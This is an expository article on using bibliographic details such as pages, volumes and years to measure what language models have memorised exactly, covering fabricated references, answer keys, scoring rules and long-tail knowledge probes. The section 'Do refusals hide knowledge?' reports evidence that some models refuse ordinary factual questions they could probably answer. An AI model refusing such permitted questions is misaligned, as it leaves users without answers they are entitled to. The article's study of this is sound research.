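# Using Page Numbers, Editions and Other Bibliographic Details to Test What Language Models Know Exactly

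## Exact knowledge, gist knowledge and why references separate them

A bibliographic record identifies a published work through fields such as title, authors, year, publisher or journal, volume and pages. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write these records without looking anything up, but they often get some fields right and others wrong in the same record. Researchers can use these mixed results to find out which facts a model has stored precisely, which it has stored only in outline, and whether its stated confidence differs between the two.

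In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2026) asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model with training data up to June 2024, for five recent papers on each of twenty computer science topics. One answer was the paper that introduced retrieval-augmented generation, a technique in which a model looks up documents before it responds. The generated record and the real one compare as follows.

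| Field | GPT-4.1's record | Published record |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Retrieval-augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks | the same |
| First author | Lewis, P. | the same |
| Next five authors | Perez, Piktus, Petroni, Karpukhin, Goyal | the same |
| Last author | Riedel, S. | Kiela, D. |
| Year | 2023 | 2020 |
| Venue | Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics | Advances in Neural Information Processing Systems |
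| Volume | 11 | 33 |
| Pages | 945–963 | 9459–9474 |

Some of the errors are near misses. The conference's entry for *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, by Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), lists twelve authors, with Sebastian Riedel eleventh and Douwe Kiela last, so the wrong name is a real co-author's, in the wrong position. The invented first page, 945, matches the first three digits of the true one, which may be chance. GPT-4.1 may have taken the year from the prompt. Niimi asked for "recent" papers and included a sample record dated 2023, and all four faulty records that the study prints beside their corrections have that year. Niimi also told the model to leave a field empty if unsure, but the model filled in the year, venue, volume and pages.

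Exact knowledge is the ability to give a specific detail correctly, such as a page number or the wording of a title. Gist knowledge is correct knowledge of what a work is and says, without its specific details. On this evidence, GPT-4.1 had exact knowledge of the title and the first six authors, but showed no exact knowledge of the year, venue, volume or pages. There is only a hint of gist knowledge, because the model cited the paper when asked about its topic but was never asked what the paper argues. The false details are fabrications, which here means specific details or whole references that a model makes up.

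Fabrications tend to fit their subject. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. They got three different titles, with the years 2002, 2005 and 2007. All three titles would suit Kalai, a machine learning theorist, but every title and year was wrong. The dissertation dates from 2001.

### How a fact gets into a model

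Developers train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. The training program gives the model a stretch of text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine the output, to make that token slightly more likely next time. Facts end up in the parameters only because they improve these predictions. For example, a model that makes "Tokyo" probable after "The capital of Japan is the city of" has smaller errors on text about Japan.

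*LensLapse* (Okada, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) presents a tool for watching this happen, and the Tokyo sentence is one of its examples. The example uses Pythia-70M, a very small open model with 70 million parameters. At step 16 of training, the output is close to noise. By step 512, common words such as "the" dominate. The probability of "Tokyo" stays near zero until about step 1,000, and the word first becomes the most likely next word at step 8,000. It then falls from first place for most of the stretch between steps 12,000 and 56,000. At the end of training, step 143,000, it is first again, with a probability of only 0.082. "Tokyo" ranks first at ten of the 38 saved stages of training.

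Models also learn statistics before individual facts in more controlled experiments. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models on biographies of invented people, each with a birthdate, birthplace, university, major, employer and place of residence. The models first learned how common each value was across the whole population. Their performance then plateaued at the level of an ideal model that knew those frequencies but nothing about any individual. The plateau lasted longer when the data included more people. The models began to connect particular names with particular birthdates only after the plateau. They also began to fabricate at the same time, making overconfident predictions about people who were not in the training data.

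If the same holds for references, a model would learn the usual years and venues of machine-learning papers well before it learned those of any particular paper, and in the meantime it could fill every field with a likely value. This parallel is only suggestive, because the invented biographies are much tidier than the web. Exposure, or how often a fact appears in the training data, clearly matters, but it does not alone determine whether a model learns the fact. *LMEnt* (2025) followed facts through training and found that models forgot some that occurred more than a thousand times while learning some that occurred ten times or fewer.

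### Closed-book answers and the knowledge boundary

A model answers closed-book when it uses only its parameters, without a search engine or supplied documents. Niimi calls this a "closed system". Most current chatbots can search the web, and if a chatbot has just opened the publisher's site, a correct page number is not evidence of what the model has stored.

The knowledge boundary is the line between what a model can answer correctly from its own parameters and what it cannot. *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) formally defines a fact as inside the boundary if, for at least one phrasing *q* of the question, the model gives the right answer *a* a probability P(*a* | *q*) above a threshold ε. The threshold must be above one half, so a model can fail even when its top answer is right. Pythia-70M fails on the Tokyo sentence because it gives "Tokyo", its top answer,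 a probability of only 0.082. The fact could still be inside its boundary if another phrasing passed the threshold.

No tester can try every phrasing of a question, so the survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes two boundaries. The parametric boundary encloses everything that at least one possible phrasing would bring out, and the outward boundary encloses what the model gets right on every phrasing actually tried. Knowledge between the two depends on the prompt. The year of the Lewis paper falls outside GPT-4.1's outward boundary because the model got it wrong with the one prompt that Niimi used, but the model might still answer 2020 if asked plainly when the paper came out. A single failure is therefore weak evidence that a model has not stored a detail, and a test that asks each question only one way will undercount what the model has stored.

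The boundary applies to individual facts, and every book or paper comes with many. People write the title and first author of a well-known paper in lecture notes, blog posts, acknowledgments and forum threads, but they write its volume and page numbers in reference lists and hardly anywhere else. Each field therefore has its own number of exposures, and a model can be well inside the boundary on a work's title and far outside it on the pages. Niimi gives this explanation for the pattern in the generated records, where titles and first authors become correct at much lower citation counts than venues or numbers. Sorting whole works into known and unknown would hide these differences, since the Lewis paper would have to be classed as one or the other.

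The year doesn't fit the explanation well. Author–year citations print it right beside the first author's name, so based on exposure alone, models should learn it early. Either something else interferes, such as the dates of other papers on the same topic, or the sample year in the prompt caused some of the errors.

### Verbatim and gist memory in people

Psychologists draw a similar distinction in human memory. Fuzzy-trace theory, developed by Brainerd and Reyna, holds that people store two records of an experience in parallel. Verbatim traces keep the surface details of what a person read, such as spelling, font, colour and surroundings, while gist traces keep its meaning. Someone who has studied the words *pine*, *oak* and *willow* can reject *maple* by recalling the actual list, or wrongly accept it because it is also a tree. Verbatim traces become inaccessible sooner than gist traces,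 so false acceptances become more likely with time. *Evaluating the validity of the simplified conjoint-recognition model* (Liu and Brainerd, 2026) gives a current statement of the theory. *Fuzzy-Trace Theory and False Memory* uses this single distinction to explain a wide variety of false memories, from laboratory word lists to events with legal consequences.

The distinction between exact and gist knowledge also applies to numbers. *Linear Spatial–Numeric Associations Aid Memory for Single Numbers* gives the example of a farmer with 5 sheep, 11 cows and 3 dogs. A person may remember the exact counts, or only that there were more cows than dogs. A reader who remembers that a book came out "sometime in the late nineties" has gist knowledge of its date.

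The resemblance to the Lewis record is clear, and researchers have begun to apply the terms "verbatim" and "gist" to language models. *Beyond Math* (2024) had models identify the speakers in a dialogue from a story. One prompt told them to retrieve the answer by direct memorization, and another told them to match relationships, key events and personality traits. Such instructions change what a model produces, but they may not switch it from one kind of memory to another. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) tested several classic findings about human memory on models and left the trade-off between verbatim and gist memory for future work.

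In the theory, the two traces are separate, but the evidence from models points the other way. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, continued training Pythia models with chosen passages mixed into the data, then studied what made the models reproduce them. The triggers were internal states that encode high-level features, and the reproduction drew on the models' general language ability. They found no support for a dedicated store of verbatim text that could be isolated and removed. They also found that a model needs a fair amount of repetition to memorize a passage, whereas people in a word-list experiment may see each word only once.

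A person's verbatim memory also fades over days, whereas a finished model has fixed parameters, so any page number it has today it will still have next month. It matters more for testing that an approximately right answer from a model is not in itself a sign of gist knowledge. When a person recalls roughly when a book appeared, fuzzy-trace theory attributes this to a trace of that book. A model that is two years off may have no trace of the book's date and may be giving the typical date for its subject, like the models on the plateau in the biography experiment. "Exact" and "gist" are best read as descriptions of what a model can answer, not as claims about separate stores inside it.

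### Recalled text, recalled fact, worked-out answer

A model can arrive at a correct answer in more than one way. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) defines verbatim memorization as perfectly reproducing a contiguous run of training tokens. The usual test is to give the model the start of a training passage and see whether it produces the rest. Factual memorization is conveying the content of a training text in different words, and the test is to ask about a fact that the model has seen only in documents. Zucchet and colleagues make nearly the same distinction. In their example, remembering the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" is memorization, while having the fact available in any wording is knowledge.

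For bibliographic details, memorizing a string of text is close to knowing a fact, because the fact about a title is its wording. With numbers, a model can do the first without the second. Suppose a model, given the Lewis reference up to the volume number, continues with 9459–9474 but cannot answer when asked on which page the paper begins. It has memorized the string but cannot use the fact within it. A tester who wants to know which of these a model has needs to ask it both to complete the reference and to answer a direct question.

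Kirchenbauer and colleagues also define stylistic memorization, in which a model reproduces the form of a training text but not its content. The fabricated half of the Lewis record fits that description closely. It gives a false journal name, volume and page range in the proper order and with the proper punctuation.

A model can also infer a detail it has never stored from other things it has learned. Volume numbers are an example. The proceedings that include the Lewis paper come out as one volume a year, and the correct records that Niimi prints put papers from 2020 in volume 33 and one from 2021 in volume 34. A model that knows the year and the pattern can work out the volume of a paper whose record it has never seen, but it can't work out that the Lewis paper starts on page 9459. Inference is also a problem for tests in practice. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that their models improved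 even on questions about invented events that the training documents had left out.

### Why references make good test material

*Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) first proposed made-up book and article references as the "model organism" of research on hallucination, the common term for plausible output that is false or has no basis in the training data. The comparison is to the fruit fly, which biologists study because it is convenient and because what they learn from it carries over to other animals. False references are frequent and easy to recognize. Titles are fixed and specific, so a web search for the exact wording usually shows whether a work exists. They are also so widely available online that the training data probably includes many of them.

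Their case concerns whole references, checked by title. Extending it to single fields keeps the main advantage, that each detail has a verifiable answer. The details of one work also vary in exposure, from the title, which everybody repeats, to a page number that only a few bibliographies print. A tester can therefore hold the work constant and vary the detail, which is hard to do with questions about history, for example.

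Many of these details also can't be worked out by reasoning. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, separate systematic facts, such as which of two numbers is larger, from arbitrary ones that no rule determines, including references. They prove that, for arbitrary facts, a model whose probabilities match the frequencies in its training text will produce falsehoods at a rate of about the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data, or higher. This is because that share is a good estimate of the share of facts that the data miss altogether. If a fifth of all birthdays in the data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has had only next-token training to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

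Kalai and Vempala doubt that this bound explains fabricated titles. Even an uncited paper tends to be listed on its author's CV, a university page and several indexes, so its title occurs more than once. They suggest limited model capacity as another possible cause. Their argument is weaker for details such as page numbers. The page on which chapter seven begins in one edition of a book may occur only once in the training data, or never, and in those cases the bound applies.

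References also have drawbacks as a test. Agrawal and colleagues point out that a claim can have a basis in the training data without being right, and give the example of the popular belief that people use only 10% of their brains. Similarly, a model that repeats a misprinted page number copied from one bibliography to the next has recalled its training data faithfully but is marked wrong. Page numbers also measure little beyond the storage of arbitrary detail. A model that gets every page wrong may still explain the argument of the Lewis paper well, so the test needs questions about content as well as bibliographic fields.

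The tester first chooses the bibliographic fields and the works, then fixes an answer key of verified answers for every legitimate edition or version. The model answers without access to sources. The tester then estimates the guess rate for each field, which is how often a model could get the detail right without having stored it, and compares the model's results with that rate. Next, the model states how sure it is of each answer. Finally, the tester scores the answers at several levels of detail, such as the exact year, within two years and within five.

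## Choosing the details to ask about and fixing the right answers

A correct detail is evidence of memory only if its guess rate, the chance of getting it right without having stored it, is low. If *n* answers are equally plausible to someone who has never seen the record, the guess rate is 1/*n* and the detail carries log₂ *n* bits of information. A coin toss carries one bit. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) calculates that a founding year that could fall anywhere in a span of about 500 years carries about nine bits. Li's calculation is for a set of factual questions that excludes answers derivable by rule.

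Real answers are seldom equally plausible. If a third of the papers on a topic came out in the same year, a model that always gives that year will be right a third of the time, however many other years are possible. The tester should therefore use the most common answer's share as the guess rate. The guess rate also depends on what else the model has learned about the work, which makes some bibliographic details nearly worthless for testing.

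### Volumes and pages at NeurIPS

NeurIPS, a large annual machine-learning conference, numbers each volume of its proceedings as the year minus 1987. The conference website lists *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, by Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in volume 33 and *Learning to Discover Social Circles in Ego Networks*, by Leskovec and Mcauley (2012), in volume 25. The volume number carries five bits of information for someone who knows only that a paper is in one of 32 volumes, but none for someone who knows the year and the rule.

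GPT-4.1 keeps the volume number consistent with the year even when it fabricates other details. Niimi prints a record in which the model moved a 2022 paper on Switch Transformers, a design for very large language models, from the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* to NeurIPS and changed the year to 2023. It gave the volume as 36, the correct number for NeurIPS 2023. In another record, it changed the year of an article in *Communications of the ACM* from 2020 to 2023 and the volume from 63 to 66, adding one volume for each year. If the model had given the right year for that article, the same rule would have produced the right volume, and a tester would have counted two correct answers when the model had remembered at most one of them.

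The diffusion paper by Ho and colleagues starts on page 6840, which can't be worked out from the year or volume number. A volume of 16,384 pages has 2¹⁴ possible first pages, so a first page carries 14 bits of information. Recent NeurIPS volumes are about that size; Niimi lists one paper from the 2021 volume that ends on page 18,943. In a test of 200 such papers, blind guessing would get about 0.01 first pages right on average. If the question were the year, with ten plausible answers, guessing would get about 20 right.

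Fourteen bits is a slight overestimate, because most pages are not the start of a paper. The 2020 conference accepted 1,898 papers, according to *Report of NeurIPS 2020*. If a model knew every starting page but not which paper each belonged to, finding the right page for a paper would still take about 11 bits of information, far more than a year carries.

The last page adds little once the first is known, because papers at one conference have similar lengths. In the 2020 proceedings of ICML, another machine-learning conference, seven consecutive papers listed by dblp, a computer science bibliography, occupy pages 32–41, 42–51, 52–62, 63–73, 74–84, 85–95 and 96–103. Four of the seven are eleven pages long, so a model that always added ten to the first page would get four last pages right. Lengths at NeurIPS vary more. The diffusion paper takes up 12 pages, the Lewis paper 16, and the paper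 that introduced GPT-3 25. Scoring the first page alone, or counting the whole range as one answer, is still safer than giving separate credit for each end.

The papers in the ICML list run in alphabetical order of first author (Abrol, Acharya, Addanki, Adlam, then three different Agarwals). A model that has picked up this ordering could tell that a paper with a first author called Agarwal starts near the front of the volume, even without having seen the paper's record. A tester should check for an ordering like this before treating a first page number as arbitrary.

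Some journals start every article at page 1. The Switch Transformers paper, for example, is recorded as volume 23, number 120, pages 1–39. A model that knows this convention can get the first page right without knowing anything about the article, and the last page only gives the article's length. The number 120 identifies the article, but most citation styles would treat it as an issue number. The journal *ACM Transactions on Knowledge Discovery from Data* has no running page numbers, so the recommended citation for *Discovering Social Circles in Ego Networks*, by McAuley and Leskovec (2014), has "Article 4" and "28 pages" instead. If a test mixes these journals with NeurIPS papers and reports one score for "pages", part of that score will measure how well the model knows each journal's conventions.

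### Comparing the details

Bibliographic details differ in how easily a model can guess them, where they would appear in its training data, and what wrong answers tend to look like.

| Detail | How guessable | Where it appears | Typical wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Exact wording very hard; topic suggests a few words | Almost anywhere people discuss the work | Real opening words with an invented subtitle |
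| Authors | First author hard; co-authors easier once the first is known | First author widely; full list mostly in databases and reference lists | A real colleague in the wrong place, or a shortened list |
| Year | Easy; often about ten plausible values | Beside the author's name in citations | A nearby year, or one typical of the topic |
| Venue | Easy; a few leading journals or conferences per subject | Reference lists and databases | A sister journal, or a preprint server |
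| Volume | Often follows from venue and year | Reference lists and databases | The right volume for a wrong year |
| Issue | One in twelve for a monthly; hard if it is a serial number | Reference lists, which often omit it | Another small number |
| Pages | First page hard with running page numbers, trivial without | Reference lists and databases | A range of plausible length in the wrong place |
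| DOI | Prefix easy; the rest varies by publisher | Publishers' pages, databases, some reference lists | A well-formed code that leads nowhere or to another work |
| Publisher | Easy; venue or subject narrows it to a few | Title pages, catalogues, references to books | Another press active in the subject |
| Edition | Easy; a small number, most often 1 | Title pages, catalogues, references to books | The edition before or after |
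| Chapter title | Hard, except for stock titles such as "Introduction" | Tables of contents; few citations | A sensible heading that is not in the book |

Researchers have tested the bibliographic fields of journal and conference papers much more than those specific to books, so the entries for publisher, edition and chapter title are based on expectation rather than test results.

A DOI, or digital object identifier, is a permanent code for a publication, and how useful it is in a test depends heavily on who issued it. McAuley and Leskovec's 2014 article has the DOI 10.1145/2556612. The part before the slash identifies the publisher, and the part after it is a number that nobody could derive from the rest of the reference. By contrast, an abstract in the *Journal of Clinical Oncology* has the DOI 10.1200/jco.2016.34.2_suppl.426, which contains the journal, year, volume, issue and page. A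 model that knows those five details can assemble the DOI, so asking for it tests the same knowledge twice.

That abstract is one of the examples in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, by Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), who scored records in BibTeX, a plain-text format for references. The test allowed web search, so its accuracy figures do not measure memory alone, but its methods can also be used in a closed-book test. Rao and Callison-Burch separate fabricated values, which have no identifiable source, from substituted ones, which belong to a different real work. When asked for the oncology abstract, GPT-5 returned another paper on the same disease, by the same first author and from the same year. The title, journal and DOI were scored as substituted but the volume, issue and pages as fabricated, although Rao and Callison-Burch describe the numbers as consistent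 with the other paper's journal. A judge cannot trace a number like "23" to a source on its own, so a tester should look up the whole wrong record before calling any single number in it a fabrication.

### Building the answer key

An answer key must cover every legitimate version of a work. Many papers appear as a preprint, then in conference proceedings, and sometimes again in a journal, with a different year, venue and page range each time. Rao and Callison-Burch built a key that allows for these multiple versions, starting with 997 papers in artificial intelligence, medicine, materials science and quantum computing.

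Rao and Callison-Burch first looked for versions of each paper in OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly works that lists where each paper is hosted. They kept journal articles, proceedings papers and arXiv preprints, and dropped copies in other repositories because these are not separate versions. This left 1,131 versions, with 134 papers having both a preprint and a published version. The share of papers with both ranged from 0.4% in medicine to 44.8% in quantum computing.

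They then requested an authoritative record for each version through the Zotero Translation Server, which looks up bibliographic data by identifier, web address or title. It returned a valid record for 955 versions, or 84.4%. It found nothing for 122 and returned a record whose title did not match for 54 medical papers. The success rate was 96.7% in quantum computing and 49.4% in medicine, where many articles are behind paywalls.

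Rao and Callison-Burch then checked the records against independent databases. Dblp had matching entries for 216 of the 247 AI papers but only 22 of the 250 quantum computing papers, because it concentrates on computer science. PubMed, an index of biomedical literature, matched 148 of the 250 medical papers. Materials science has no comparable database, so its answers come from the Zotero records alone. Where sources disagreed about the year, Rao and Callison-Burch used the majority value. For volume, issue and pages, they preferred the journal version over the proceedings and the proceedings over the preprint. They also removed 66 items, including corrections, editorials and whole proceedings volumes that OpenAlex had indexed as papers, which left 931.

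A tester who relied on a single database would have had more gaps. ML Anthology, an online catalogue of machine-learning papers, gives no page numbers in its entry for the diffusion paper by Ho and colleagues, so a tester could not use it to score a model that answered 6840.

Rao and Callison-Burch count a field as correct if it matches any version in the key, but their method for finding versions almost certainly misses many arXiv preprints. It found one for only five of the 247 AI papers, though AI researchers routinely post their conference papers there. As a result, the study lists an arXiv citation for a paper published at ICML among the genuinely wrong venues. By the study's own principle, an answer that cites the preprint of a conference paper is citing another version and is not a hallucination.

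If the tester accepts details from any version, a record that combines the preprint's year with the journal's page numbers could pass on every field and still match no version that exists. To catch this, the tester can score each field against all versions, then check whether a single version matches the whole record.

### Two page ranges for one paper

Even a single version of a paper can circulate with two sets of bibliographic details. Rao and Callison-Burch use the 2012 social circles paper as their example of an isolated error. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, got the title, authors, year and venue right but gave the pages as 539–547. The answer key had 548–556, so the response was marked as fabricated. Rao and Callison-Burch interpret the nine-page shift as typical of a model that has stored a paper's length but not its position in the volume.

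A simpler explanation is that Gemini gave a page range that was already in circulation. ML Anthology's entry for the paper by Leskovec and Mcauley gives the pages as 539–547, as Gemini did. The bibliography site researchr, which lists the authors in the other order as McAuley and Leskovec (2012), gives 548–556. Gemini had web search and may have copied 539–547 from a page it found, or it may have stored the range. Either way, the example is not good evidence that models remember a paper's length without its position in the volume.

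*Attention Is All You Need*, by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), introduced the transformer design behind today's language models. Its page numbers also differ between sources. ML Anthology gives 5998–6008, and Researchr gives 6000–6010. For both papers, the two ranges are equally long, so two paginations of the same proceedings seem more likely than a typing error. Unless the tester can establish which printing each range comes from, the answer key should accept both.

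The social circles paper would cause trouble in other bibliographic fields too. The conference's website lists Leskovec first and researchr lists McAuley first, so a question about the first author has two defensible answers. The 2014 journal version has a shorter title, a different venue and a different year. If a tester asks when the two researchers published the paper and the answer key lists only 2012, a model that correctly gives the journal version's year will be marked wrong.

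Volume numbers can also be ambiguous. A library catalogue lists the printed proceedings of the 2020 conference under NeurIPS (2021), as volume 33 of the series, printed in 27 physical volumes. "Volume 10" and "2021" are therefore both correct for one of those physical volumes, even though it is part of volume 33 and comes from the 2020 conference. Books add to these difficulties because a new edition can change the page numbers throughout.

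### Deciding what counts as a match

The tester also needs rules for comparing an answer with the key. Rao and Callison-Burch ignored capitalization and formatting codes in titles, put page ranges into one format and required the exact four-digit year. They listed 141 name variants for their 40 journals and conferences, so that "NeurIPS" would match *Advances in Neural Information Processing Systems*. Such rules settled 93.6% of the scored fields. A language model judged the remaining 1,472, and a human who rechecked a sample of such judgments agreed with 80.4% of them. Part of the disagreement again involved versions, because the model tended to treat a preprint's DOI as belonging to a different paper when the human recognized the same work.

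The main rule for authors was lenient and compared only the first author's surname. Under this rule, 90.7% of author fields were correct. When Rao and Callison-Burch required all surnames to match, the figure fell to 79.6%, and it fell to 79.5% when the surnames also had to be in the right order.

Wrong names account for only part of the drop of 11.1 percentage points. Of the 310 records that passed the lenient rule and failed the strict one, 33% had a shortened author list and 17% had extra names. Another 27% differed only in the form of a name, such as the placing of "Ó" in an Irish surname. Only 23% had largely different co-authors. So about three points of the drop came from formatting and fewer than three from clear substitutions. A strict rule is worth using only after the tester has standardized accents, prefixes and multi-word surnames.

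Scoring rules also need to cover shortened author lists. Niimi accepted a co-author list if everything in it was correct, so "Brown and others" would not count as an error. A model can therefore avoid losing points by naming fewer people. Rao and Callison-Burch's strict rule would fail the same answer, so the model would lose credit for names it got right. Reporting how many names the model gave and how many were correct avoids both problems.

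### Wording the question

A question must identify the work without giving away the answer. Rao and Callison-Burch asked for a paper's record by quoting its title and naming its first author, but not giving its year, venue, volume or DOI. This identified the paper, but the model could copy the title and first author from the question, so only the other fields should count in a test of memory. To test the title itself, the tester has to identify the work another way, such as by its author and main argument, and check that the description fits only one publication.

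Niimi gave only a topic and let the model choose the papers. This tests titles without revealing them, but the tester cannot prepare an answer key in advance, and the model is likely to choose works it recalls relatively well.

A model can copy details from examples in the prompt into its answers, as may have happened with the sample year 2023 in Niimi's test. The true years of the four faulty records dated 2023 were 2020, 2020, 2021 and 2022. Niimi attributes the wrong years to the model's estimate of when a topic was most active. That may be right, but the request for "recent" papers and the sample year would also favor later dates, and four records are too few to separate these causes. Any influence from the sample was limited, since GPT-4.1 correctly dated the diffusion paper to 2020 with the same prompt, and none of the four faulty records contains the sample's volume 12, issue 3 or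 pages 123–145.

An example answer in the prompt can influence the model's answers, so a tester can describe the format instead, such as "a four-digit year". To find out whether an example matters, the tester can run the same questions with sample years of 1995, 2010 and 2023. If the wrong answers shift with the sample year, they are coming from the prompt.

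## Choosing works the model has seen often, rarely or never

The sample should range from works that appear many thousands of times in the training data to works that cannot appear there at all, so that a tester can find where each field goes from mostly right to mostly wrong. If every work is famous, a model may get nearly all the titles right, and the score won't show how well known a work must be before the model stores its title. A sample of only obscure works is equally uninformative, because nearly all the page numbers will be wrong. Most published works are near the rare end of the range, and their details belong to what researchers call the long tail, the many facts that each appear rarely in the training data.

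### Two early studies of rare facts

Two groups independently measured the effect of exposure in late 2022. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the documents relevant to each of a set of trivia questions in five open text collections, then put the questions to models trained on those collections. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", the relevant documents were those that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when about ten documents were relevant and more than 55% when about 10,000 were.

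People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also tested the effect of exposure directly. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, picked 100 questions at each level of frequency, deleted every document relevant to them (about 30% of the collection) and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, and about as badly on questions that had had few.

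*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) instead used Wikipedia page views, which are easy to obtain and don't require access to the training data. Its test, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions of 16 kinds, such as who directed a film. GPT-3 answered 35% correctly overall but only 19% of the 4,000 questions about the least viewed subjects. GPT-Neo, a far smaller model with 6 billion parameters, answered 15% of those 4,000 correctly.

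Some of those correct answers were probably guesses. Accuracy was high on questions about which country something is in, and it had no relation to popularity, because names often suggest the country. Similarly, if a model in a bibliographic test gets volume numbers right as often for obscure papers as for famous ones, it is probably working them out from the year rather than recalling them.

Mallen and colleagues expected larger models to improve mainly on popular facts. Kandpal and colleagues found that larger models also improved on rare facts, but calculated that BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents.

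### Li's seven tiers of obscurity

More recently, Li designed the Incompressible Knowledge Probes to estimate the undisclosed sizes of commercial models. The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. One question in tier 1 is about the capital of Norway, one in tier 5 is about the year the town of Eliot, Maine, was founded, and one in tier 7 is about which river the Bolshaya Khopa in northern Russia flows into.

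GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions, but about 82% of its candidates fell into the two easiest tiers even when the prompt asked for obscure facts. A model can't write reliable questions about facts it doesn't know. Li therefore took most of the harder questions from outside sources: 557 from Wikidata, a free database of facts, and 345 about computer scientists sampled by citation count. The other 97 were mostly written by hand.

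Li then sorted the questions into tiers using six models of increasing capability. Tier 3, for example, holds questions that the third model answered correctly and the second did not, and tier 7 holds those that no model answered correctly. Li dropped about 15% of candidates because a weaker model got them right and a stronger one got them wrong, which usually meant that the question was ambiguous. Other filters removed answers that a rule could produce, researchers with very common names, and machine learning researchers, whose work is unusually prominent in training data. Li also added identifying details to the Wikidata questions, since a name like "Putnam" could refer to a town or a county. A later audit flagged 89 more questions, leaving 1,311.

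The researcher questions ask for a person's subfield and for one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with their work. Full credit requires both, and the second item must match a file of evidence about that person. The subfield alone earns half credit, because otherwise a model could do well by naming popular subfields. A tester could likewise ask for an obscure book's argument and one checkable detail, since a plausible summary is easy to produce from the title.

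Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and count:

accuracy = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points to the score, and size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.910). Estimating size from a score is much less precise, because a difference of eight points changes the estimate by a factor of 3.2, which is also Li's 90% error band in each direction. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which gives an estimate of 4.7 trillion parameters and a band from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

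Li's first version estimated GPT-5.5's size at 9.7 trillion parameters. *Sanity-checking incompressible knowledge probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026) found that the code raised negative tier scores to zero, although the paper said it did not. It also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of those about researchers. Correcting both problems cut the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, which Sturb and LawrenceC offered as evidence that the method was unstable, not as the model's true size. Li accepted the criticism, and the revised version no longer penalizes wrong answers, so tier scores can't go negative.

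For choosing works, the trend matters more than the size estimates. Larger models recall more obscure facts, but models of a given size have not improved noticeably over time. Li measured a gain of 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and this result held in every check that Sturb and LawrenceC ran. GPT-5.5 correctly answered 67% of the tier 6 questions, all of which a trillion-parameter model had missed. The early pessimism about size therefore looks overstated, although Li's tiers and Kandpal's document counts measure rarity differently. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) combines model size and topic frequency in one formula for factual recall. A tester should expect the useful range of exposure to differ between models.

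Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94% on tier 6 largely because Li put questions in that tier when the model answered them. A bibliographic test can avoid giving any model this advantage if the tester sorts works by an outside measure of exposure.

### Do refusals hide knowledge?

Li scores a refusal as zero, the same as a wrong answer, and argues that the scores of heavily safety-tuned models are therefore lower bounds on what those models know. In the main example, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. On tier 5, the older model refused 15% of questions and the newer one refused 85%. Li reasons that if Sonnet 4 knows at least as much as its predecessor, most of the gap comes from its policy on refusing.

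That condition may not hold. Li found that newer models in a family often know more than older ones, but not always, and Anthropic doesn't disclose the size of either model. The older model also gained from guessing, because naming the right subfield earned half credit and a wrong one wasn't penalized.

A comparison within one model is better evidence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 11 points lower when it reasoned before answering, which Li attributes mostly to extra refusals. Its stored facts were presumably the same in both modes, so it probably refused some questions it could have answered. Some of the lost points may still have been lucky guesses, and "lower bound" is too strong a term for a score that includes guesses. Li concedes that hidden knowledge is plausible but unproven.

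The scoring rule can greatly change estimates of model size. When Li raised the penalty for a wrong answer from zero to two points, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.7, which refuses often, rose from 538 billion to 1.5 trillion parameters. The estimate for GPT-4.1, which rarely refuses, fell from 2.2 to 1.3 trillion. A bibliographic test should count refusals separately from errors in every stratum, then repeat the refused questions with an instruction to give a best guess. Correct answers more often than chance would show that the model knew something about the questions it had refused.

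### How much a model can store

Li's reasoning depends on models having a limited capacity for facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured that capacity by training models on invented biographies whose information content they could calculate exactly (this Li is Yuanzhi Li, not the designer of the seven tiers). The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random data and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Researchers therefore often give a range of 2 to 4 bits. The true maximum may be higher, because *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) reports that some earlier studies, including Morris and colleagues' study, used too little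 tuning and computing power to reach it on larger datasets.

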